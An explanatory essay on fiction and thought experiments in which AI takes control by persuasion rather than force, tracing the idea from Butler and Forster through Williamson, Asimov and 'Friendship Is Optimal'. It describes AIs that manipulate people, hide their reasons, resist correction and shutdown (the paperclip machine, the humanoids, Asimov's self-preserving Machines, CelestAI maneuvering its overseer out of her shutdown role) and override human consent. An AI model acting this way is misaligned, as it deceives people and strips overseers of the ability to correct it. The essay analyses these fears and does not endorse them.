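# Stories of AI That Defeats Humanity by Persuasion, and What They Reveal About Public Fears

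## What makes these stories different from tales of robot uprisings?

The best-known science fiction stories in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes control of the world from human beings are about war. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then sends armed machines after the survivors. In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), humans lose control without such a war. They live comfortably on a spaceship where machines feed, carry and entertain them, and after centuries of this they can hardly stand up and no longer run the ship.

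In these stories, a machine achieves a fixed goal by serving, advising, charming or flattering people, who hand over control more or less willingly. The machine usually obeys its makers, and the harm comes from the job they built it to do. A robot uprising, by contrast, begins with disobedience. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", rebel against their owners and destroy them, and writers have reused that plot ever since.

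### The terms

An *optimizing AI* is a machine that picks whatever actions best advance the goal its makers gave it, whether or not they would approve of those actions. A satellite navigator is a humble example: if its goal is the shortest journey time, it will send lorries past a primary school at half past eight to save a minute. The *objective* is the goal as it actually stands in the machine, which may differ from what the makers meant. (The same gap opens without computers. A manager who wants satisfied callers, but pays staff for each call they close, has made closed calls the objective and will get short calls.)

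*Persuasion* means getting people to agree by argument, offers, charm or advice, honest or not, as when a friend talks someone into seeing a dentist. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, as when a mother makes her grown son feel guilty so that he cancels a holiday. *Coercion* is getting compliance by force or threat, as a mugger does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion in nearly the same words and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. *Pacification* leaves people alive and content but no longer able or willing to direct their own affairs. A well-meaning family can do this to an old man by taking over his bills, shopping and driving until he could not manage a week alone and no longer wants to.

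It is hard to say where manipulation begins. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and manipulation as the part of it that deliberately gets around the person's ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes awareness, describing manipulation as working without its target's full knowledge or understanding. Philosophers have not settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that one person might use on another, including charm, guilt, nagging, and making the target doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the influencer's advice. A definition based on hidden influence covers deception but misses nagging and guilt trips,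 which the victim notices. The machines in these stories usually use charm and encourage dependence on their advice, neither of which requires a lie.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm from the process of manipulation from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation subverts a person's own deliberation, which harms them even if nothing bad follows. This distinction helps with stories whose victims are happy. People tricked by a machine into a pleasant life can still object to the process. If the machine told them the truth throughout and they are content, neither harm is obvious. A reader who still feels that something has gone wrong must be objecting to something else, most likely that nobody can now change course.

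### The paperclip machine

The standard illustration of an optimizing AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It resists every attempt to correct it because it evaluates each option by its current goal, and a future in which it has a different goal would contain fewer paperclips.

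The machine in these stories doesn't have to hate anybody. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point in 2015 to a teacher of AI, whose classes kept having a discussion the teacher called "the Terminator Conversation", about whether machines might turn evil. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. Hawking compared the risk to somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill without bearing the ants any ill will. He added that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

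The thought experiment has critics. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many of the real examples of AI learning a wrong goal come from very simple systems, such as one that collects keys and ignores the chests they open. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, so more argument is needed to show that a slightly wrong goal could become a catastrophic one. The paper concedes that wrong goals may be hard to detect, especially if the AI has an incentive to hide them. Critics also question whether the AI would have a fixed goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), researchers separated the errors that AI models make consistently from those that vary between attempts. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned and acted for longer, and smarter models were not reliably more coherent. The researchers concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex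 tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal.

That counts against the paperclip machine as a forecast, and perhaps even more against a plot in which a machine steers people towards one goal for decades. Bostrom's narrower point, that a machine can do harm without malice, still holds, because it is also true of a machine that fails incoherently.

### Why a machine might persuade rather than fight

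Bostrom's superintelligence could use force. In the same paper, he writes that it could kill anyone who might interfere, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block them. An optimizing AI would choose whichever option served its goal best, and there are several reasons why that might be persuasion.

The oldest difference is that persuasion takes less effort than force, an argument first made about human rulers. In October 1949 Aldous Huxley, who had written *Brave New World*, sent a letter to George Orwell, whose *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had just come out. In the letter, which appears in Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world*, Huxley praised the book but doubted that a ruling class could keep its boot on people's faces indefinitely. He expected it to find "less arduous and wasteful ways of governing", such as conditioning infants and hypnotising adults with the help of drugs, and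 to bring its subjects to love their servitude.

Force also provokes resistance, which brings losses of its own. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models this as a game. A machine that gives no weight to human welfare needs zinc for its paperclips, and people own the zinc. The machine moves first and either buys or steals. If it steals, people either let the theft pass or punish it at some loss to themselves. Let *S* be the machine's gain from unpunished theft, *E* its gain from trade and *P* its loss when people punish the theft. Then *S* > *E* > −*P*, so theft is the machine's best outcome if people let it pass and its worst if they punish it. People will punish the theft if doing so harms them less than losing the zinc, and a machine that foresees this will buy.

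Thompson, an economist, then takes away people's protections one at a time. If people cannot punish the machine but can flee to a rival, the first machine must limit what it takes or lose its suppliers. If there is no rival, a patient machine still leaves people part of what they make so that they keep making it. If the machine has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the machine has to pay for goods before they are made. People fare worse at each stage, but the worst outcome occurs only when they have no credible punishment and no escape, and the machine is short-sighted.

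The model is about trade, which doesn't require deception, so it explains why a machine might seek agreement but not how honest it would be. It also assumes that the machine needs something people produce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it would, at least for a time, because even an AI out of human control would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. Great skill at persuasion would give such an AI influence over that industry. It might spend a long time earning someone's trust before misusing it, and the misuse could be as slight as nudging that person toward one of two actions.

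Sometimes persuasion is the only means available to the AI. Bostrom considers a superintelligence on an isolated computer that can only exchange text with its handlers, and suggests that it might talk them into letting it out. In fiction, the restriction is often a rule that the machine may not injure people, or may not act on them without their consent. The rule is meant to protect people, but it makes consent the only obstacle between an optimizing AI and its objective, so the AI devotes all its intelligence to obtaining that consent.

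### The plot in four steps

Most of these stories share an outline, and the paperclip machine can be fitted to it.

1. Someone gives the machine a goal. A stationery company tells its new AI to make as many paperclips as it can.
2. The goal needs people's cooperation. People own the wire, the land and the power stations, and their laws decide what a factory may do.
3. People give it willingly. The machine pays mine owners a good price, runs the electricity grid for less than the old operator did, and gives ministers advice that works. Taken singly, each bargain is a sensible one.
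4. They can no longer take it back. Forty years on, no living engineer can run the grid without the machine, and switching it off would cut the power to every hospital in the country.

(The browser game *Universal Paperclips* gives the player the machine's part in a similar sequence.)

The third step looks like ordinary commerce or ordinary good government, and for a long time it may be nothing worse. The fourth step makes the story a defeat. Bostrom calls one version of it a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

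What happens after that depends on the machine's objective. If the objective includes people, because the makers asked for their safety or happiness, the machine has a reason to keep them, and the story usually ends with them pacified. If it doesn't, people are safe for about as long as they are useful to the machine. This is also true of Thompson's traders, whose threat to withhold future output works only while the machine cannot produce the goods itself.

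### Borderline cases

Some well-known stories follow part of this outline but lack the third step. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer compels obedience with deadly force and offers the benefits of its rule only afterwards, when people can no longer refuse. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulation of ordinary life, and most of them do not know it, so they have not agreed to it. One character does fit the outline, because after escaping he finds the real world miserable and bargains with the machines to be put back.

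Stories about people who use machines for propaganda are a separate category. In the Japanese animated film *Doraemon: Nobita's Sky Utopia* (2023), a scientist builds a mind-control device to rule a false paradise. The scientist sets the goal and uses the machine as a tool. Governments already worry about real cases of this sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers people who use AI to push others into harmful decisions, and political actors who may use it to spread extremist views. The two categories can overlap, because a propagandist might give an AI a goal and let it choose the targets and methods. It would then be an optimizing AI, but one with a malicious owner. The report notes that much of the evidence on such misuse is also relevant to AI that manipulates people to escape human control.

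### What dominated AI stories in 2018

Persuasive machines were not the usual picture of AI when the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, studied stories about AI with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The resulting Royal Society report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (December 2018), drew on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others. It found that the prevailing stories gave AI a body, usually a human one, and tended towards utopian or dystopian extremes. The stories also had a narrow range of creators, protagonists and types of AI.

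The Royal Society gave three reasons why AI in stories usually has a body: people take themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human work, and film and television need something to show. It also noted a smaller group of stories about AI without a body, such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". Many persuasive machines belong to this group, since a voice or a line of text is enough to persuade someone.

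Workshop participants attributed the extremes to storytelling, which favours conflict and makes a perfect world dull. This makes it harder to write a plot in which nearly everybody says yes to the machine, so authors often include one character who refuses. Participants also said that the great fears about AI are the reverse sides of the great hopes. Freedom from work turns into obsolescence, and machines that satisfy every desire leave people no longer needing each other. An uprising story can leave out the hope, but a persuasion story needs it because the hope is what the machine offers.

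These findings predate ChatGPT by four years, and the Royal Society's *AI narratives* project page carries a notice that its content may not reflect the latest thinking. They came from expert discussion about the English-speaking West, chiefly Britain, rather than a systematic count of stories. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) pointed out that Japanese fiction more often shows the intelligent machine as a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. The stories, games, films and series discussed below are likewise examples, chosen because persuasion drives their plots, and they don't show how common such plots are.

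## Where did the machine that wins by serving people come from?

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He expanded the article for another paper two years later, then gave the argument to a character in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Erewhon is a country hidden behind mountains, and a traveller who reaches it gets into trouble for carrying a watch. Centuries earlier a professor had written a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which so alarmed his countrymen that they destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. (They spent several years arguing about a mangle that washerwomen were fond of, and chose a figure that just condemned it.)

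### Small, welcome steps

The professor argues from evolution that future machines may not be as dull as today's, since conscious animals descend from creatures with no more consciousness than a mollusc, which has hardly any. He answers the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that red clover cannot either without a bee to carry its pollen, and that people similarly help machines reproduce.

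A better objection is that machines work for their owners, who scrap them when they stop being useful. The professor agrees, and thinks this is how machines gain power. He says "they serve that they may rule", because owners keep and copy the machines that serve them best, so useful machines multiply.

Meanwhile, the owner is no longer free to stop relying on machines. A manufacturer who uses inferior machines suffers at once, and the professor reckons that a nation that lost all its tools and the knowledge of how to make them would die out in six weeks. Nobody has to choose between freedom and servitude, because each new machine improves on the last and people get used to it. In this way, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

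He expects machines to treat people about as well as people treat their horses, because the machines will need human beings to feed, repair and build them. (Thompson's zinc owners were safe on similar terms.) He even grants that people may be far better off than they are now. But he cannot bear the thought of his own race coming second to anything, so he wants the machines destroyed while people can still survive the loss.

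Butler's machines have no objective and make no offers. Satisfied customers do all the selecting, so the argument doesn't require a clever machine. It is weaker on what "rule" means, since a country that would starve without ploughs depends on them but doesn't take orders from them. Another Erewhonian philosopher makes a related reply, that tools are extra limbs people keep outside their bodies. This reply came from a second newspaper article, which Butler credited with leading him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit* (1877), a theory he thought quite sound.

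It is unclear how much of the professor's alarm Butler shared. Some reviewers read the machine chapters as a joke at Charles Darwin's expense, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition. Still, the worry belongs to its decade. *On the Origin of Species* had come out in 1859, and a Victorian who accepted that better-adapted forms displaced older ones, and who had watched the railways spread, might well have wondered whether machines would displace people.

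### From comfort to worship

The novelist E. M. Forster, who later named *Erewhon* as an influence in an essay, shows in *The Machine Stops* (1909) what living among Butler's dependent people might be like. Vashti lives alone in a small six-sided room underground. Buttons bring her food, music, clothes and a hot bath, and she knows several thousand people without ever meeting them. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the Earth, asks her to visit. She can't understand why, because she can already see him on a glowing blue plate. The plate doesn't convey nuances of expression, but people long ago accepted the picture as good enough.

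Comfort has weakened her body first. She is about five feet tall and pale as a fungus, with no teeth or hair. When she tries to set out for Kuno's room, the tunnel outside her door frightens her so much that she goes back in. Later, on the way to the air-ship, a passenger drops his book. The floor of his own room would have lifted it back to him, but this one doesn't. Instead of picking the book up, he feels his arm muscles to find out how they have failed him.

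The Book of the Machine is an instruction manual that lists which button to press for every need. Vashti keeps it by her bed, and she kisses it three times and murmurs "O Machine!" when she is sure nobody is watching. When Kuno reminds her that men made the Machine, she tells him that one mustn't say anything against it. On the air-ship, the passengers keep telling each other how far they have advanced, thanks to the Machine, and then ask the attendant to cover the window because the Himalayas give them no ideas.

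Few people in this world ever face force. The authorities punish serious offenders with "Homelessness", putting them out on the surface, where the air is supposed to kill them. Kuno gets to the surface without permission, and mechanical worms drag him back. Later the Machine begins to fail. Strange gasps interrupt the music, the bathwater smells, and people complain and then get used to the faults. No one alive understands the whole system, so no one can repair it. When it stops, Vashti and Kuno die together in the wreckage, knowing that a few people still live on the surface.

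In Forster's story, people surrender to the Machine willingly and lose any way back, but the Machine has no goal and nobody persuades anybody. The Machine never speaks, and a human committee publishes the Book and hands down punishments.

In 1947 E. M. Forster described "The Machine Stops" as a reaction to one of the early heavens of H. G. Wells, whose novels had promised happiness through planning and science. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel reads it as a story of technological alienation that also commented on a growing culture of screens. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly, so the American magazine writers who came next may well have come up with the idea independently.

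### The free trial

Jack Williamson's long story "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, and Sam Moskowitz later reprinted it in his anthology *Doorway Into Time*. In the story, the machine has an explicit objective and goes from door to door.

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, and he is behind on his loans. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming shop that was not there the week before, full of small, black, graceful machines called humanoids. Each wears a yellow plate engraved with the Prime Directive: "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm." A single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all.

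The humanoids sell themselves much as an appliance firm sells its products. Their glossy booklet shows a woman stooping over a stove and then lounging in a negligee while a humanoid serves her. Underhill sees at once that women will find it irresistible, and women choose 86 per cent of mechanicals sold. The humanoids also offer a free home trial with no payment in advance.

When he gets home the next day, his wife Aurora has accepted. The humanoid has already cleaned the house, cooked lunch, given their daughter a music lesson and done Aurora's hair. He asks her to send it away, she starts to cry, and he gives in.

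To receive the full service, householders must sign a separate document assigning their property to the Humanoid Institute, which calls this a legal formality. Underhill never signs. One of his salesmen resigns because a humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. A customer returns an android she bought the week before. The bank, which has received a large deposit from the Institute, calls in Underhill's loans, and when he goes back to plead, there are humanoids behind the counter. They file for his bankruptcy. The judges and lawyers all have humanoid assistants by now, so the case takes only a few days, and then a bulldozer knocks down his showroom.

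The humanoids tell very few lies. The first one Underhill meets says they have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. That is true, but he doesn't find out until later how they did it.

### Where service becomes coercion

The Prime Directive requires the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them. During the trial these instructions rarely conflict, because a household wants dinner and clean floors. But when someone wants to do something risky, the two do conflict, and guarding comes first.

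Underhill discovers this in his own house. The new doors have no knobs, and he can't work the bathroom taps, because somebody might drown himself. The humanoids clear out his workshop and offer him equipment for shaping soft plastic. His wife, Aurora, loses her stove, her needles and her car. They take away her novels, which are about unhappy people in danger, and then her sweets, because even slight excess weight shortens life. Their son Frank loses his football, his skates and his pocketknife. He runs away, and a humanoid brings him back. Their daughter Gay still has her violin, but she gives it up because, she says, she will never play as well as the humanoids, however hard she practises.

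The change from service to coercion falls between two replies. On the first evening Underhill orders the humanoid out of his house, and it answers that it cannot leave unless Aurora requests it. At that point she can still end the trial. Later he finds her in tears, and she asks him whether they can ever get rid of the things. The humanoid at his elbow replies that its function is to serve all men, forever. Nobody in the room has raised a hand, and the family has signed nothing, but it no longer matters whether Aurora agrees. (Underhill had met coercion earlier, in the bankruptcy court.)

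The Underhills' lodger, an ill old man named Sledge who invented the humanoids, reveals what they do to people who stay unhappy. His discovery of a new physical force had led to a war that ruined Wing IV, and he built the humanoids so that nobody could start another. He lived among them contentedly for years. Then a man crossed mountains and burning lava to shoot him. The humanoids overpowered the man and hurried him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he had a silly grin. He knew his own name but not why he had come, and he kept whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy. The humanoids told Sledge that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis.

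Sledge went to see the rest of the planet. The humanoids had banned most sports, and they had banned science because laboratories are dangerous. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex, and kept anything lethal out of reach so that nobody could commit suicide. People sat around with nothing to do, and Sledge decided that this futility was worse than war.

Sledge tried to rewrite the Directive and could not, because he had designed the central brain to protect its orders from human meddling. He had been afraid that politicians would turn his machines into weapons. Bostrom's paperclip machine comes to resist correction by its own reasoning, but Sledge had built the resistance in himself. He had also planned ways to introduce the service with as little opposition as possible, which partly explains the humanoids' smooth arrival in Two Rivers.

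Sledge's one remaining privilege comes from an old order that the humanoids never touch, help or hinder him unless he asks, which they seem to respect. In his rented rooms, he and Underhill secretly build a weapon that should destroy Wing IV from a distance, but nothing happens when they fire it. A humanoid breaks the lock, disables the machine and explains that Sledge's freedom has always ranked below the Prime Directive. The humanoids knew about the project from the start and let him finish because his invention will give them unlimited power, which they can use to serve people on every world of every star.

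Sledge collapses. The danger is over, so the order not to help him applies again, and the humanoid stands by while he fights for breath. Underhill then thinks to ask it to call a doctor for Underhill himself, and it agrees at once.

After an operation, Sledge no longer remembers inventing the humanoids, and he tells Underhill that he is happy. A humanoid drives Underhill home. Underhill is frightened that it will notice how he feels, so in the story's last attempt at persuasion he assures it that he is perfectly happy too and won't need surgery. He sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

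### What Williamson said he was afraid of

In a 1991 interview with the critic Larry McCaffery, Williamson said that he wrote the story just after the war, when science fiction was under the shadow of the atomic bomb. He was worried that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. The theme in his notes was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". In the story, Sledge's discovery makes plutonium weapons look old-fashioned. The bomb also came up elsewhere in the same issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its editorial, "Too Perfect Plastic", was about Teflon and mentioned that the Manhattan Project had needed materials able to withstand the corrosive gases used in processing uranium.

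Williamson gave a second explanation in the same interview. He spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother, terrified of the place, kept him too long in a crib that his father had built. He said he had felt smothered by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". He thought this feeling gave the story its emotional force, though he noticed the connection only much later. Both explanations are memories more than forty years old, but he connected only the bomb with what he was consciously doing in 1947.

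### The same defeat with a happier narrator

Williamson then continued the story in a novel. Tangent Online's *Dimension X* records that *Astounding* serialised it in the spring of 1948 and Simon & Schuster published it as *The Humanoids* in 1949. American radio broadcast a version of the original story in April 1950. *Astounding*'s editor, John W. Campbell, had asked for a different ending involving human psychic powers.

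The humanoids in the novel are less candid. The president of one world discovers that his trusted military aide is a humanoid in disguise. The hero is a physicist called Clay Forester. When his wife complains of boredom, the humanoids give her a drug that wipes her memory and leaves her cheerful. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic gifts and tries to alter the central brain. He fails, and the humanoids treat his mind. He wakes thirty years later and finds he no longer has any reason to resist. A former rebel leader shares his enthusiasm, and humanity is about to colonise another galaxy, attended by the humanoids.

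Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* contrasts the "chilling" conclusion of the first story with a more hopeful novel. Williamson, however, meant the novel's ending as a tragedy seen by people who had been brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He told McCaffery that perhaps fifty newspapers reviewed it and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. The confusion is understandable, because the novel leaves the reader inside Forester's altered mind, and he sincerely believes he is happy. In the first story, the reader stays with Underhill, who knows he is lying when he says he is happy. Forester's contentment isn't evidence that the humanoids were right, because the treatment would have produced it either way.

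The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the novel was the best nontechnical account yet written of how real AI would probably behave.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in *Astounding* in June 1950 and closes his book *I, Robot*. Asimov's robots obey three laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders, and the third to protect itself, but neither may override a higher law. The laws resemble Williamson's Prime Directive but rank the duties explicitly.

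In 2052, four huge computers called the Machines direct the world's economy, one for each region, and have ended famine, unemployment and war. They can't enforce their advice, but people follow it because it is good. Lately, however, small things have gone wrong. World Steel has made too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, fears this could be the first step towards a final war. He takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behaviour, and they eliminate the explanations one by one.

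A fault in the Machines seems impossible, since they correct themselves. No human can check, because each Machine is the product of ten rounds of computers designing more complicated computers. Byerley asked one of them, and it answered that the matter "admits of no explanation". Bad data would not cause a fault either, because a Machine compares each new fact with everything else it knows. If someone told it that July in Iowa averages 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to give an answer.

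That leaves disobedience. Byerley has found that the people responsible for the troubled projects belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who object to taking orders from a computer. He thinks they are ignoring the computer's advice in order to discredit it. He wants to ban the Society and make every applicant for an executive or technical post swear that he is not a member.

Calvin starts her argument from a fact that Byerley has overlooked, that the Society's members have all fared badly. A rival plant bankrupted one of them, and he now works for that competitor in a lesser job. The canal engineer left his post after the Machine blamed his calculations, although he swore it had first given him different figures. The mining company is selling out, and the steel directors are losing control of the industry.

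1. When an executive ignores the Machine's advice, his disobedience becomes part of its data. It learns how far he tends to stray and slants its next answer so that he ends up in the right place anyway. The Society therefore can't be the cause of the errors.
2. If the Machines are sound, their data are sound and nobody can effectively disobey them, then the errors are deliberate.
3. The Machines work for all humanity and not for any single person, so for them the First Law must mean that no Machine may harm humanity, or let it come to harm.
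4. Economic upheaval harms humanity most, and its likeliest cause would be the destruction of the Machines. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves.
5. So they are removing the few people who threaten them, and doing each of them as little damage as possible.

She explains the Machine's odd answer in the same way. It would hurt people to know that they had lost control, so the Machine refuses to give any explanation.

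The fourth step is instrumental convergence in a machine whose goal is to protect people, and it appeared sixty-five years before Hawking described the idea to the teacher.

Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one. People were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic forces they didn't understand. She thinks the change may be wonderful, because the Machines do understand those forces and have made every future conflict avoidable.

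Her evidence is weaker than her confidence suggests. She has only four sets of misfortunes and one evasive answer, and when Byerley tells her that she is guessing, she admits it. By her reasoning, a Machine's mistake would look the same as part of a plan. She does make one testable prediction, that any attempt to suppress the Society will repeatedly run into trouble, but the story ends before Byerley can try.

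The period in which Asimov wrote explains some of her relief. Byerley says that earlier generations fought wars they thought inevitable, that these wars settled nothing, and that atomic weapons then made another round impossible to survive. The story came out less than a year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Deseret News (2026) also places it in the context of the nuclear age. Googe (2017), in a thesis on Asimov's robot stories, finds that Asimov still believed after the Second World War that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict.

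### Nearly the same rule, opposite verdicts

Williamson and Asimov shared a magazine and an editor, and Asimov had set out his laws in *Astounding* five years before the humanoids appeared there. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation of "With Folded Hands" for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard describes science fiction as a kind of dialogue in which stories comment on earlier stories. Williamson's story could be read this way as a reply to the early robot stories, and "The Evitable Conflict" as Asimov's answer. The dates allow this reading, but Williamson, in his own account of where his story came from, mentions the bomb, his childhood and an abandoned draft about an astronaut with a robot companion, and not Asimov.

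Much of the disagreement comes from whom the machine protects. The humanoids guard each person separately, so any risk to anyone, even from a knitting needle, is a reason to step in. The Machines guard humanity as a whole, which lets them ruin a businessman and ignore a smoker. During Byerley's tour, one regional official lights a cigar, another stubs out a cigarette and a third drinks whisky, all of which the humanoids would have stopped or restricted. People in Asimov's world also still have work to do. The whisky drinker points out that no Machine can grade cotton, because expert buyers do it by feel and can't explain how.

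Byerley's other hosts sound more like Forster's characters. The official in Shanghai cheerfully calls his job a sinecure, since the Machine does all the work. His European colleague compares her region to Greece under the Romans, which she calls "a sort of death, but it was restful". The man with the cigar insists that his region could manage without its Machine, though nobody has tried. These people are closer to being pacified than Calvin argues.

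Williamson's humanoids are more honest than Asimov's Machines. They announce what they are going to do and then do it, by force if necessary. The Machines never touch anyone, but they manipulate people by giving misleading advice and hiding the reason. If manipulation is wrong in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, then Calvin has approved of a wrong that the humanoids seldom commit. Later writers could use both models, and in the online story "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012) the machine is as attentive as a humanoid but needs people's consent.

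Both machines end war, so the two stories differ over what people should be willing to give up for peace. Sledge has seen the result and would rather have the danger back. Calvin, who has not seen it, tells Byerley that the best future for humanity might be a pastoral society with fewer people, or one divided into castes, or anarchy, and that the Machines will take people there without telling them. Aurora Underhill at least knows what she has lost, whereas nobody in Calvin's world can find out if Calvin has guessed wrongly about the Machines.

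## How does persuasion end humanity in “Friendship Is Optimal”?

A writer using the name Iceman published the novella "Friendship Is Optimal" online in November 2012. The AI in the story may not copy or alter anyone's mind without that person's consent, a rule that would have stopped Williamson's humanoids. Humanity dies out even though the AI never breaks this rule.

The novella is fan fiction, an amateur story set in someone else's fictional world, here the children's cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. *MLP*, an essay by a viewer who was not much impressed by the cartoon at first, calls it perhaps the most unexpected of the pony stories appearing at the time. Its author, Iceman, announced it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, as a story about "an optimizer", and later wrote *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016) for the same forum. *Friendship is Optimal*,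 a volunteer-written plot guide on TV Tropes, lists drawing attention to AI safety among Iceman's reasons for writing the story.

Hasbro, the toy company that owns the ponies, commissions an official online game from a studio called Hofvarpnir. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is a leading AI researcher. For an earlier game she built an AI called Loki, which showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down. She fears that a badly made AI will destroy humanity, so she builds the pony game around an AI meant to be good for people. It appears to players as the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, and many readers call it CelestAI to distinguish it from the cartoon character.

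### The objective and the rules

CelestAI's objective is to "satisfy values through friendship and ponies". *Values* are whatever a person wants out of life, and because these differ between people, CelestAI has to study each person individually. *Friendship* means that the satisfaction must come through the company of others. The objective includes *ponies* because Hasbro was paying for a pony game, and as a result everybody who accepts CelestAI's offer has to become a pony.

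In the fifth chapter, titled *Что выдержит рынок?* ("What Will the Market Bear?") in the Russian translation, a depressed programmer in Seattle builds an AI cruder than CelestAI. He shows it photographs of smiling people and tells it to make everyone else like that. The AI asks him about psychology and genetics, then gives him the recipe for a very contagious virus that locks the jaw muscles in a permanent smile. CelestAI has got into his computer by then and stops it. Lars, who runs the business side of Hofvarpnir, protests that the man obviously didn't mean this. CelestAI replies that it is obvious only to another human being, because the AI had nothing but the photographs and an instruction.

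Hanna's objective is far better than that because it refers to what people want, not to an outward sign of it. CelestAI tells Lars that most of what people want can't be reduced to pleasure. Hanna also added rules that require CelestAI to tell the truth to Hofvarpnir's current employees and to shut down if the chief executive, Hanna, orders it to. It may not upload people against their will, and it needs spoken or written agreement for every change it makes to a mind. But the rules hardly limit what it may say to everyone else to get that agreement.

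At first people agree to very little, because Equestria Online is only a game. They play it on a tablet called a PonyPad, and CelestAI builds a psychological profile of each player. CelestAI then spends six months learning to upload people. A copy of the person's mind wakes up in the game with a pony's body, and it can't return to the human one because the scan destroys the brain.

CelestAI worked out the method on people who were about to die. It told them they had a 5 per cent chance of survival, and 129 signed. The fourteenth patient was the first whose mind came through intact, and by the fortieth CelestAI put the chance of success at 95 per cent. The experiments killed 23 people with terminal cancer before the method was reliable. These patients gave the best consent in the story, because they heard the odds and had very little to lose.

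### What CelestAI offers each person

CelestAI describes its technique to Lars quite openly. It goes through a person's life looking for whatever they want most and don't have, and it offers them that. Sometimes it flatters people by agreeing with what they already believe and exaggerating it. It rarely lies, because it can't upload anyone by force and so has to care whether people trust it. (Thompson's machine bought its zinc for a similar reason.)

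Hanna is the only person who can switch CelestAI off, and she at first refuses to upload. CelestAI then appeals to her sense of responsibility. It points out that it must obey a shutdown order from "the chief executive of Hofvarpnir, Hanna" even if somebody has forced her to give it, and that many powerful people stand to lose from mass emigration. Anyone who threatened her could therefore kill everybody who had already uploaded. Everything CelestAI is reported to have told her is true. Hanna flies to Osaka and uploads, becoming a pony called Princess Luna. Since she is now neither the chief executive nor Hanna, CelestAI no longer has to obey her.

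CelestAI exploits the loneliness of David, a young man who plays the game. He has had no luck with women, and CelestAI tells him that attractive students chase a minority of "alpha bad boys" and that he grew up being lied to about what girls want. TV Tropes notes that the story takes no position on whether this is true. Either way, the claim deepens a grievance David already has. He has also grown fond of Butterscotch, a shy unicorn in the game who needed a friend and whom he defended from a bully. CelestAI plays Butterscotch, as it does all the game's characters.

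The next chapter, *Глава 6. Стимулирующие системы* ("Incentive Systems") in the Russian translation, opens with David waking up as a blue unicorn called Light Sparks. He remembers Kansai airport and getting on a train, but then only a blurred impression of a hospital trolley, so he can't recall anything he may have been told at the clinic. He can walk on four legs without practice. CelestAI explains that it rebuilt the part of his brain that controls movement and gave him new memories of how to use the body. It says that his agreement to become a pony covered all this, and that most people don't grasp what that simple phrase involves.

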